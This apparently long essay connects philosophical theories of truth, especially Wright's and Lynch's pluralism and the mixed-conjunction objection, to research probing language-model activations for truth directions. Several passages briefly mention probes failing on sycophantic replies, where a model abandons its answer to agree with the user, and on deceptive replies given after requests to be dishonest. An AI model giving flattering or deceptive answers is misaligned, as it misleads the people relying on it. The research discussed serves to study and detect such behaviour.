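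Deflationists regard truth as thin, but they say the word is useful because it lets people generalise. Jones can say "Everything Smith says is true" to endorse all of Smith's claims without listing them or even knowing what they are. A deflationist can accept every difference between the four kinds of correctness, but would attribute those differences to the subject matter (cities, words, numbers and rules) rather than to truth itself.

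### Several ways of being true

The correspondence theory of truth looks most plausible for claims about cities, and the coherence theory for claims about sums and laws. Pluralists conclude that truth consists in different properties in different areas. The modern version of this view comes from Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992).

Wright begins with platitudes about truth, statements that supposedly anyone who understands the word will accept. They include the schema itself, "To assert something is to present it as true", and "A statement can be true without being justified, and justified without being true". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth*, Wright tests a candidate property, such as corresponding to the facts, by substituting it for "true" in every platitude. If the platitudes all remain true for statements in some area,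 the property can serve as truth in that area.

Wright's main alternative to correspondence is superassertibility. A statement is superassertible if someone could find a justification for it that would survive any further scrutiny and information. This is a plausible account of truth for claims about whether a joke is funny, since it is hard to see how a joke could be funny if nobody could ever have reason to think so. It is much less plausible for "Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died", which may be true although no evidence survives. Arithmetic is in between. Any statement with a sound proof is superassertible, because the proof would survive whatever we learn later. But if some arithmetical truths are beyond any possible proof or other justification, mathematical truth can't be superassertibility either.

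Wright holds that there is one concept of truth, which the platitudes define, and several properties that fit it. In the usual analogy, people had the concept of water as a clear liquid that fills rivers long before anyone knew it was H₂O. People can therefore have a concept without knowing the nature of the property behind it, and in principle more than one property could fit the same concept.

Lynch (2009) argues that truth is a single property which other properties can "manifest" in different areas. He defines it by its role. For example, a belief is true just when things are as they are believed to be, and true beliefs are the ones it is correct to hold. Correspondence might play this role for statements about cities, and superassertibility for statements about what is legal. Lynch compares this to being red as one way of being coloured, though he doesn't think the two relations are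 quite the same. Wright objects that being manifested by correspondence would presumably be one of truth's essential features, so correspondence would need that feature too in order to manifest truth, which means it would have to manifest itself. Lynch has replied, and the dispute continues.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) classifies a view like Lynch's as moderate pluralism because, on that view, all truths share some truth property. Strong pluralists deny that any such property exists.

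### An argument with mixed premises

Consider this argument:

1. The number of people in this room is 17.
2. 17 is prime.
3. So the number of people in this room is prime.

The first premise is factual and the second is mathematical. The argument is valid, which on the standard account means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. But if the first premise is true because it corresponds to the facts and the second because it coheres with the rest of arithmetic, it is unclear which property passes from the premises to the conclusion. If "true" simply has two meanings, calling the argument truth-preserving equivocates between them.

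Christine Tappolet made this objection in 1997, and *Strong Alethic Pluralism and the Fragmentation of Logical Validity* (Strollo 2026) also credits an earlier version to Timothy Williamson. *Validity for Strong Pluralists* (Cotnoir 2013) lists three options for pluralists: deny that mixed arguments are ever valid, admit a general truth property, or give up the standard account of validity. Pluralists can't plausibly deny that mixed arguments are valid, since people rely on them whenever they count something and then do a sum. If pluralists admit a general property, Tappolet asks, "why isn't it the only one we need?"

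JC Beall replied in 2000 with an idea from many-valued logic, which uses more than two truth values. Logicians call some of these values "designated", meaning good enough to count as true, and call an argument valid if designated premises guarantee a designated conclusion. A pluralist can treat factual truth and mathematical truth as two designated values. Tappolet answered that all truths then share the property of being designated, and that it is hard to believe this property isn't a kind of truth.

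Cotnoir tries to avoid shared properties altogether. In a version with two kinds, every statement gets a pair of numbers, the first for factual truth and the second for mathematical truth. "Paris is in France" gets ⟨1, 0⟩, "17 is prime" gets ⟨0, 1⟩, and a simple falsehood of either kind gets ⟨0, 0⟩. "And" multiplies the numbers place by place, "or" takes the larger number in each place, and "not" swaps 0 and 1. An argument is valid if the value of its premises, joined by "and", can never exceed the value of its conclusion in either place. Take this mixed argument:

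> Paris is in France or 17 is even. 17 is not even. So Paris is in France.

Let the value of "Paris is in France" be $\langle a, 0\rangle$ and that of "17 is even" be $\langle 0, b\rangle$. The first premise then has the value $\langle a, b\rangle$ and the second has $\langle 1, 1-b\rangle$. Multiplying them gives

$$\langle a,\ b(1-b)\rangle = \langle a, 0\rangle,$$

because $b$ is either 0 or 1. This is exactly the value of the conclusion, so the argument is valid. The calculation never compares factual truth with mathematical truth, and Cotnoir proves that it approves the same arguments as ordinary propositional logic.

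Cotnoir's method answers the objection about arguments, but it has the odd consequence that a conjunction of two truths of different kinds can have the same value as a simple falsehood. For example, the value of "17 is prime and Paris is in France" is ⟨0, 1⟩ times ⟨1, 0⟩, or ⟨0, 0⟩. Cotnoir deals with mixed conjunctions in separate work.

### "17 is prime and Paris is in France"

Everyone agrees that this conjunction is true, but a pluralist has to explain in which way. It joins a factual claim about Paris to a mathematical claim about 17, so neither factual truth nor mathematical truth covers the whole sentence.

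One proposal ranks the ways of being true and gives a conjunction the lower-ranked way of its two halves. If correspondence outranks coherence, a conjunction with one half true in each way is true by coherence, which seems to ignore the half that is true by correspondence. Douglas Edwards suggested in 2008 that a conjunction is true in a further way that only conjunctions have, because each half is true in its own way. Cotnoir, in *Generic truth and mixed conjunctions*, objects that this implicitly introduces a general property of truth. Any statement can be joined to itself, and "*p* and *p*" has Edwards's property exactly when *p* is true in some way or other. All truths therefore share the property of forming a true conjunction with themselves. Edwards (2009) replied that the truth of the two halves fully explains the truth of the conjunction, so a general property isn't needed to explain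 it.

Lynch can answer both objections more easily. On his view, a mixed argument preserves the one property that all truths have, and a conjunction is true because each half has some property that plays the truth role. Any pluralist can define a general property of being true in the factual way, the mathematical way, or any of the others. Nikolaj Pedersen accepts this property but argues that it depends on the specific ones and is less fundamental than they are. The objections are therefore a serious problem for strong pluralism but a minor one for moderate pluralism.

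A bigger problem for moderate pluralism is that there may be nothing for it to explain. R. M. Sainsbury argued in 1996, following Quine, that we can explain the differences between truths about trees, cruelty and humour by the differences between those subjects. We can likewise explain the difference between truths about Paris and truths about 17 by the fact that Paris is a city and 17 is a number, and it isn't clear what we learn by adding that truth differs too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pluralists have not yet answered this objection adequately.

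### From one direction to one property

Could experiments on language models help settle the matter? One might argue as follows:

1. One direction in a model's activations separates true from false sentences of every kind.
2. So the model has one concept of truth.
3. So truth is one property.

Even if one direction perfectly separates the true test sentences from the false ones, the apparent unity of truth may come from how the researchers labelled them. Poulis and colleagues define truth for all their tasks as agreement with a sentence's label, whether the sentence is about a city or a sum. This is sensible for an experiment, but a pluralist could say that the label marks the general property "true in one way or another". A probe trained on such labels could find a shared direction even if several more basic properties made the sentences true.

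The first premise also faces a logical limit. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language that obeys ordinary logic can't define truth for all its own sentences. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, applies the same reasoning to probes with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe scores it as true and true if the probe scores it as false, so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma tried such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe had been 94% accurate on 36 ordinary test sentences, but its scores on these sentences showed no clear pattern. The argument rules out a perfect probe for any language that can describe the probe, but it has little bearing on kinds of correctness. It applies equally to a non-linear probe or a whole set of probes, and Tarski's theorem already applies to arithmetic alone.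 Some philosophers respond to such paradoxes by positing more than one truth property, but they don't divide truth by subject matter.

A single truth direction may not correspond to a single concept of truth, because researchers may be able to read off information that the model doesn't use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found both general truth directions and directions specific to one kind of statement, then pushed the model's activations along each. Pushing along a specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may play no part in causing truthful output. If so, the general direction is a poor candidate for the model's concept of truth, although one type of intervention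 can't rule it out.

A concept of truth should also be logically consistent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires a belief-like representation to be coherent across different wordings of the same content and across statements built with logical words such as "and" and "not". Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. The paper adds that coherence alone is not enough. For example, the statements in a work of fiction can be consistent with each other without being true.

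The last step fails for a different reason. People used the word "jade" for two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, until the chemist Alexis Damour distinguished them in the nineteenth century. A model trained on older writing about jade might well have one direction for it. From that direction we would learn something about how people used the word, but not how many minerals it covered. Similarly, a model might learn one concept of truth from human writing even if Wright is correct that several properties fit that concept.

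Separate directions wouldn't refute the view that truth is one property either. A mercury thermometer and an infrared camera measure the same property, temperature, by unrelated mechanisms. A model might likewise check "Paris is in France" by recall and "17 is prime" by calculation, and store the results along different directions, even if both statements are true in the same sense.

### What the theories predict about activations

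On their own, the theories of truth predict almost nothing about activations, which are evidence about how a model arrives at a claim. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out that correspondence determines what a claim must match to be true, but not how anyone arrives at a true claim. In one of its examples, a language model may write a program in one attempt, or it may run the code, read the error messages and revise. The program has to meet the same conditions to work in either case.

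A correspondence theorist can therefore accept either one direction or many, and so can a coherence theorist. If a direction tracked how well a sentence fits the model's other information, that would not show that truth *is* coherence, since coherence might only be the model's best evidence for truth. Deflationists have some reason to expect a shared direction. A model that reads "Everything Smith says is true" has to apply this to whatever Smith says next, whether about cities or sums, so a common code for "accept this" would be useful. For a deflationist, that code would reflect the function of the word "true" rather than a deeper nature that all truths share.

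A shared direction would be compatible with the pluralism of Wright and Lynch, because both hold that there is a single concept of truth. A philosopher who thought there were several *concepts* of truth would have more reason to predict separate directions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that anyone has ever held this view, and the prediction would still depend on the assumption that a model stores each concept along its own direction.

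### Testing mixed conjunctions

We could learn more about the model by testing it on mixed conjunctions than on single statements, though this can't settle what truth is. To evaluate "17 is prime and Paris is in France", a model has to combine a mathematical judgment with a factual one. If the model stores the two kinds of truth in incompatible forms, combining them should be harder than combining two factual judgments or two mathematical ones.

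*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes how researchers usually build conjunctions for such tests. They join two statements from the same topic, chosen so that the truth of one is independent of the truth of the other and half of the conjunctions are true. Each statement must therefore be true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%. The same method would work for joining a mathematical statement to a factual one.

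A high AUROC on these conjunctions would not be enough. Suppose that the probe merely adds up separate scores for the two halves, with +1 for a true half and −1 for a false one:

| Halves | Sum of scores | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | True | True |
| One true, one false | 0 | False | True |
| Both false | −2 | False | False |

The true "and" sentences all score 2 and the false ones score 0 or −2, so the AUROC is 1. It is also 1 for the "or" sentences, where the true ones score 2 or 0 and the false ones score −2. The probe would therefore have a perfect AUROC on both tests without distinguishing "and" from "or".

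A better test keeps the two halves the same and changes only the connective. "17 is prime and Paris is in Egypt" is false, but "17 is prime or Paris is in Egypt" is true, so the truth score should rise. When both halves are true, or both are false, changing the connective doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. Any rise in those cases would show how much the word "or" shifts the score, and researchers could subtract it. They would also need to try the halves in both orders, in case the probe mostly reflects whichever half comes last, and to run the same test on pairs of facts and pairs of sums. If the score matched the truth of the sentence for those pairs but not for mixed ones, that would be good evidence that the model represents the two kinds of truth differently. If it matched for all of them, the model would probably have a common representation of truth that it can use in logical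 operations. Neither result would refute Lynch or Edwards, who agree that the mixed conjunction is true.

No published study seems to have run this test on sentences that mix kinds of correctness. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on single statements about six topics in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on compound sentences, but both halves of each sentence came from the same topic. Every probe met their criterion for success, which was to do better than chance on both "and" and "or" sentences, though "or" was harder in three of the topics. Poulis and colleagues joined pairs of facts about cities and tested arithmetic separately. Ying and colleagues also kept their five kinds of statement in separate datasets. Bao and colleagues' topics include the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical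 elements. Since the last two depend largely on convention, researchers could build a first mixed test of factual and conventional correctness by pairing the existing sentences differently.

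## Does a probe trained on one kind of truth work on the others?

A probe trained on one kind of truth often works on the others. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements and tested each probe on the other four kinds. A probe trained only on definitional statements separated true from false empirical ones with an AUROC of 0.99. They also found directions that work for one kind of statement and hardly any other. How far these results apply to the four kinds of correctness depends on what the five sets contain, because their labels don't match the philosophical distinctions very closely.

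### Five sets of statements

For four of the sets, the researchers asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro to write 300 to 600 true claims. The prompt for the empirical set asked for "basic, widely-known facts" that were uncontroversial and easy to verify. Gemini then made false versions of the claims by adding "not", changing a quantity, replacing a key term with its opposite or inserting wrong information. The researchers removed poor or ambiguous items by hand, and each of the four sets ended up with about 600 true and 600 false statements. The ethical set consists of 4,000 short items from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments.

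| Set | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information": this is not wrong | "I told the jury the correct information": this is wrong |

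In the first four sets, each statement appears as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." In the ethical set, the user describes an action and the model's reply is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions. Ying and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of the reply and fitted logistic regression at layer 33. They picked this layer and method because the probes transferred best among the five sets. Probes at other layers may transfer less well, since transfer can vary from layer to layer, as Poulis and colleagues found for negated sentences.

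Each probe scored above 0.95 on new statements of its own kind, and all five transferred well to the other four kinds. Results were much the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But probes trained on the five kinds scored only about 0.55 on replies in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user, and on statements that follow a request to be dishonest.

Ravfogel et al., in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of how a shared direction could form. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a model can predict the next words better if it represents whether the text so far is true. When they trained a very small model on artificial data with this property, it first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. The explanation would extend across kinds of correctness if texts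 with correct definitions also tend to have correct facts, which seems likely for textbooks and encyclopedias.

### Why good transfer can come with near-perpendicular probes

We would expect two probes that transfer well to each other to point in similar directions. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Ying and colleagues found that it was close to 0 for most pairs of probes, even the definitional and empirical ones. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained probes for answer correctness on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba. They trained one probe on each of seven question sets and found that most pairs had a similarity below 0.5. They concluded that truth has a different geometry in each task.

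Ying and colleagues think that plain cosine similarity is the wrong measure. Most of the variation in their activations lies along fewer than 200 directions out of 8,192. A probe's weights along the remaining directions have almost no effect on its scores, so training hardly constrains them, but they count fully towards the cosine. The remedy is to weight each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of those activations, the weighted similarity of two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

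$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.01. Let one probe be (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). Their plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look almost opposite. Their variance-weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83. The probes differ only in the weight they give the second number, which barely changes between statements, so they give similar scores.

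Across all pairs of training and test sets, the weighted similarity predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. (An R² of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a line.) In simulations, the R² was always at least 0.95 for the weighted similarity but fell as low as 0.01 for the plain cosine.

The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. Since $w^\top \Sigma\, w$ is the variance of a probe's scores on the test statements, the whole formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores. If a probe trained on empirical statements ranks them almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will rank them well too. The weighted similarity is therefore close to a restatement of the transfer result and doesn't explain it. It does show that a right angle between two probes is poor evidence that they measure different things.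 This weakens the geometric part of the argument by Azizian and colleagues, but many of their probes also failed to transfer, and using a different similarity measure doesn't change that.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) offers another explanation, that the low cosines result from the training method. A fitted probe learns the peculiarities of its own dataset as well as what the datasets share, whereas a difference of means keeps the shared part. The two explanations are compatible, and both are reasons not to infer much from the angle between two logistic-regression probes.

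### What a jointly trained probe can show

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their sets, including the ones on lying. It did about as well on each set as the best probe trained on a single set. They concluded that general truth directions exist even where probes trained on one set fail to transfer to another.

That conclusion needs care, since a joint probe can succeed without any common feature in the model, as in the earlier example of two truth directions at right angles. These are the scores when empirical truth lies only along axis one and mathematical truth only along axis two:

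| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, true | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empirical, false | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mathematical, true | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematical, false | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A probe trained on only one kind of statement doesn't work on the other, but a probe trained on both classifies every statement correctly. It does so by adding two unrelated signals, only one of which is active for any given statement. With thousands of dimensions available, a single probe can do this for many kinds of statement.

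Something like this may be happening in Azizian and colleagues' data. A probe they trained on all seven question sets performed about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes. They take this as a sign that the seven directions are roughly at right angles, because overlapping directions would interfere when added. That isn't quite right, since seven copies of the same direction would add up to that direction without interfering. Their stronger evidence is that a probe trained on six of the sets did substantially worse on the seventh. Leaving one kind out separates the two possibilities, because if every kind has its own axis, training on more kinds never helps with a new one.

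A pooled direction can also mostly reflect one kind of statement. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) took pairs of sentences that differ only in a true or false ending and found the direction along which the pairs' activations differ most. In an early version of the experiment, which pooled eight categories of fact, this "global" direction in a small Qwen model had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction for one category, statements about continents. Pooling also reduced accuracy, especially on a varied mixture of statements, where the single direction reached an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.84 for a probe that could use the whole activation. On a more uniform dataset, the scores were closer, at 0.79 and 0.85. These models had at most three billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

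For the lying sets, the joint probe shows only that one weighted sum can be fitted to all of them. The evidence for a shared direction is much stronger for the five kinds of truth, because probes trained on one kind transfer directly to the others, which they could not do if each kind had its own axis.

### Removing the shared directions

Transfer from one kind to another doesn't exclude further directions that serve only one kind. To look for them, Ying and colleagues used a method called iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly finds a direction and deletes it:

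1. They fitted a probe to all the sets together and scaled its weights to a vector $v$ of length 1.
2. They replaced every activation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$, which leaves nothing along $v$ for a later probe to use.
3. They fitted a new probe to the altered activations and repeated the process until they had five directions, all at right angles to each other.
4. They did the same with smaller groups of sets, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional ones, to remove what only those sets had in common.
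5. They fitted probes to one set at a time and tested them on the others.

The first shared direction classified 85% to 100% of items correctly, depending on the set, and did worst on logical statements. By the last step, the researchers had removed 14 directions according to the main text, or 21 or 22 according to the appendix. The probes they then fitted to single sets were still accurate on their own set, but most were near chance on the others.

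Applying the same procedure to the table above gives a joint direction of (1, 1). Deleting it moves a true empirical statement from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and a true mathematical one from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5). An empirical probe still works perfectly on empirical statements but now ranks mathematical ones in reverse. The reversal gets weaker with more kinds. If there are ten kinds, each on its own axis, a probe's signal after the deletion is 0.9 of the original on its own kind and −0.1 on any other, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in noisy data. So a model with no common truth feature could produce both an accurate shared direction and a set of kind-specific ones.

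Five shared directions could reflect fewer than five shared features. Logistic regression rarely captures the whole difference between the average true and the average false activation, so the next round finds some of the difference that remains. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ideal for erasing a concept, but say they chose it because it yields several accurate directions.

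The procedure does rule out the simplest view, that a single direction holds all the model's information about truth. Deleting that direction would then have left nothing for the single-set probes to detect. It is less clear that these probes detect particular kinds of truth. For instance, when Gemini invented false claims about fictional characters, it may have followed a pattern that it didn't follow for triangles. A direction that picked up this pattern would accurately separate true from false claims in the fictional set, but it wouldn't transfer to the other sets and would have little to do with truth in fiction.

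### Erasing one kind of truth

In a second analysis, the researchers used a method called LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the activations as little as possible. After they erased definitional truth, for example, new probes trained on definitional statements scored about 0.5. They then trained new probes on the other kinds of truth.

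Those probes still separated true from false statements of their own kind almost perfectly, so the information that identifies a true definition isn't needed to identify a true fact. But probes that had worked on all five kinds before the erasure now worked on only some, depending on which kind was erased and which kind the probe was trained on.

This is good evidence that the kinds overlap only partly, but it doesn't show how large the separate parts are, because even a small difference between two kinds can keep one fully readable after the other is erased. Suppose that going from false to true moves a definitional statement by (1, 0) and an empirical one by (1, 0.1). The two directions are almost the same, and each probe transfers perfectly. Erasing the first axis removes definitional truth and leaves empirical truth with only the 0.1 on the second axis. A probe may still classify empirical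 statements perfectly from that 0.1 if statements vary little along the second axis for other reasons.

Ying and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model in which any group of sets can share some directions, to find which groups best account for the transfer scores before and after erasure. Most of the capacity went to directions shared by three to six sets, and little went to directions shared by all of them or found in only one. This is the basis for the "spectrum" in the paper's title, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. On this picture, asking whether there is one truth direction or several overlooks the directions that only some sets share.

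### Steering with general and specific directions

For the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they pushed activations along truth directions, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong}).$$

Then they added a fixed multiple of a truth direction to the model's activations at layer 15 and measured again. The 14 specific directions raised the difference by an average of 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Because the difference is between log probabilities, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, respectively. The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favored the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and minimal where it favored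 the wrong one. The useful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

These results don't establish that the model uses kind-specific truth and ignores general truth. The specific directions came from older collections of factual sentences as well as the five new sets, and some of the older collections cover narrow topics such as chemical elements. "Specific" here often means specific to a topic within factual truth. The test questions were factual too, which favors directions found in similar material. The general direction also had to cover the flattering answers as well as the honest ones. The researchers suggest this is why it failed, and a direction trained only on the flattering answers did even more harm. A general direction fitted only to the five kinds of truth might do better,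 and a test on questions about definitions or logic might favor different directions.

### What the labels cover

All these results are about the five sets as labelled, and several of the labels are debatable:

| Statement | Set | Kind of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O | Definitional | Factual, since chemists had to discover it |
| Paris is the capital of France | Empirical | Factual, but the fact depends on a convention |
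| Water boils at 100 °C at sea level | Empirical | Factual now, though the Celsius scale once made it true by definition |
| 99 < 100 | Logical | Mathematical |
| Peter Pan can fly | Fictional | True in a story because its author wrote it that way |

The definitional set seems to consist of sentences that could appear in a glossary. Some, like the one about triangles, are strictly true by definition, but others, like the one about water, report discoveries that dictionaries now include. The paper's table shows three definitional examples, one of which is the sentence about water, but three is far too few to estimate how many sentences in the set report discoveries.

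Even a modest share of empirical statements in the definitional training set could inflate transfer. Suppose that definitional and empirical truth lie on separate axes, as in the joint-probe example, so that a purely definitional probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on empirical statements. If one in five of the "definitional" training statements is actually empirical, a difference-of-means probe will point along (0.4, 1.6) instead of (0, 2). With random noise of standard deviation 0.25 on each axis, this probe's AUROC on empirical statements is about 0.91. The actual AUROC is 0.99, and I see no reason to think that mislabelling produced all of it, but the figure is not a clean measure of transfer from definitional to empirical truth.

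The logical set has a similar problem. It mixes laws of inference with comparisons of numbers, so we can't tell from its scores how well a probe handles arithmetic.

None of the five sets is dedicated to conventional correctness, and none includes judgments under a rule, such as whether a chess move is legal. "Paris is the capital of France" depends on a convention, but it reports that convention as a fact about France, so it is an ordinary factual statement. The ethical set is closest in form, because each reply is a judgment about an action and the labels follow what people generally recognize as wrong. But it tests conventional correctness only if morality is a convention, which many philosophers deny.

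The fictional set may be more informative. "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" is true according to the comics but not literally true, since Captain America doesn't exist. If a probe trained on facts about the world also works on such sentences, it must be tracking something broader than agreement with the world, perhaps agreement with the relevant source. That gives some reason to expect it to work on the rules of chess, which are also true according to a source. But a sentence about a famous character also states a well-documented fact about popular culture, and the model may treat it as one.

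Invented words would allow a stricter test of definitional correctness. A researcher could tell the model that a "dax" is a red cube and then score "A dax is red" and "A dax is blue". The correct answer would follow from the definition alone, and even Quine accepted such definitions. To test conventions in a similar way, a researcher could give the model the rules of an invented game and then score statements about which moves are legal.

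### Could the probes be tracking familiar wording?

True sentences about well-known subjects probably appear in a model's training data more often than false ones. If probes respond to how familiar a sentence is, they could transfer across all five kinds without tracking truth. The prompt's request for widely known facts makes this worry more serious.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how much the separation of true from false statements depends on wording. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them into French or Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were using perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. For one family of models with public training data, they confirmed that perplexity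 tends to be higher for text whose phrases are rarer in that data.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, true and false versions of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences were easy to separate at first, with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the AUROC fell as the altered sentences became less familiar. The same happened with most of the ten models and across all four datasets, although the size of the effect varied a lot. A small Gemma model lost almost no accuracy, while the largest Llama model lost accuracy fastest. Restricting the test to questions the model answered correctly did not make the separation more robust.

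Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so they were not testing transfer. Their results show that the information itself gets harder to read when the wording is strange. They don't show that a truth direction measures familiarity, because typos may simply make a sentence harder to process. Two of their findings also fit poorly with familiarity as the full explanation. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but it hurt the probes more than typos did relative to the change in perplexity. Topics with more familiar wording were also not consistently more robust. For example, questions on electrical engineering held up better than questions on American history, although the engineering questions had less familiar wording.

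Other evidence supports this. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text, described earlier, classified truth badly. In the ethical set, the replies "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong" are both ordinary sentences, and which one is correct depends on the action described, so a probe can't succeed there by recognizing the more familiar sentence. It might still respond to how expected a reply is in context, which is harder to separate from truth.

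Negation could also raise the scores somewhat. Gemini made some of the false statements by adding "not" or "never" to true ones, so these words are probably more common among the false statements in all four of the sets it wrote. A probe that gave a little weight to negation would gain a little accuracy on each set. This can't explain an AUROC of 0.99, because many false statements contain no negation. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* argues more broadly that the lack of realism in artificial true/false datasets limits how far results carry over to text that a model writes itself.

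*Rift* (2026) trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive replies about one subject (geography, science or history), and each probe reached an AUROC of exactly 1 on the other two. These perfect scores may mean little, because there were only 12 facts per subject and, as *Rift* warns, the probes may have learned the surface structure of the replies.

Researchers could test whether the probes track truth or familiarity by matching true and false statements for perplexity, or by choosing cases where the false statement has the lower perplexity. If probes trained on definitional statements still picked out the true empirical statements, familiar wording could not explain the transfer.

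### Logical form and model capability

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements, in eight Llama models. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
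| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed such failures on the probes. Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is in the weaker models, since four different types of probe gave similar results in the stronger ones. The threshold of 0.5 is low. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, so some of the apparent differences between models may be differences between layers.

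Haller and colleagues found that negation did not hurt probe performance when they trained new probes on the negated sentences. This is consistent with the failures in weaker models, because a new probe can find a truth direction that an old one misses.

Bao and colleagues also checked that the direction comes from the model's training rather than from the probe itself. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROC on new statements was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1 for the trained model.

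Their probes also carried over from statements to answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements generally did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. On trivia questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. A probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. These results seem to conflict with the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues reported, but they trained their probes on the model's own right and wrong answers. Clear-cut statements may give a probe a cleaner signal to learn from, since a wrong answer can reflect a gap in knowledge, a misread question or a mistake in the reasoning.

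More capable models don't handle every change to a sentence better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model handled negation best, but its separation of true from false deteriorated fastest under unfamiliar wording. Ying and colleagues found similar patterns of transfer between kinds of truth in their 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

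## Does mathematical correctness share a direction with factual correctness?

Mathematical and factual correctness seem to share a direction for simple statements. A probe trained only on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" can separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly. The same probe does much worse on sums with two or three steps, so a difference in subject matter can't fully explain where it fails. When researchers probe a model's own answers instead of finished statements, the directions for mathematics and factual recall differ much more.

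### Nine tasks about cities and sums

Poulis and colleagues built six tasks from facts about cities and three from arithmetic. Within each group, later tasks take more steps to check.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille |
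| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Double counting over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and exactly 1 is in Greece: Athens, Munich, Paris, Berlin, Beijing, Boston |
| One-step sum | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two-step sum | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three-step sum | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

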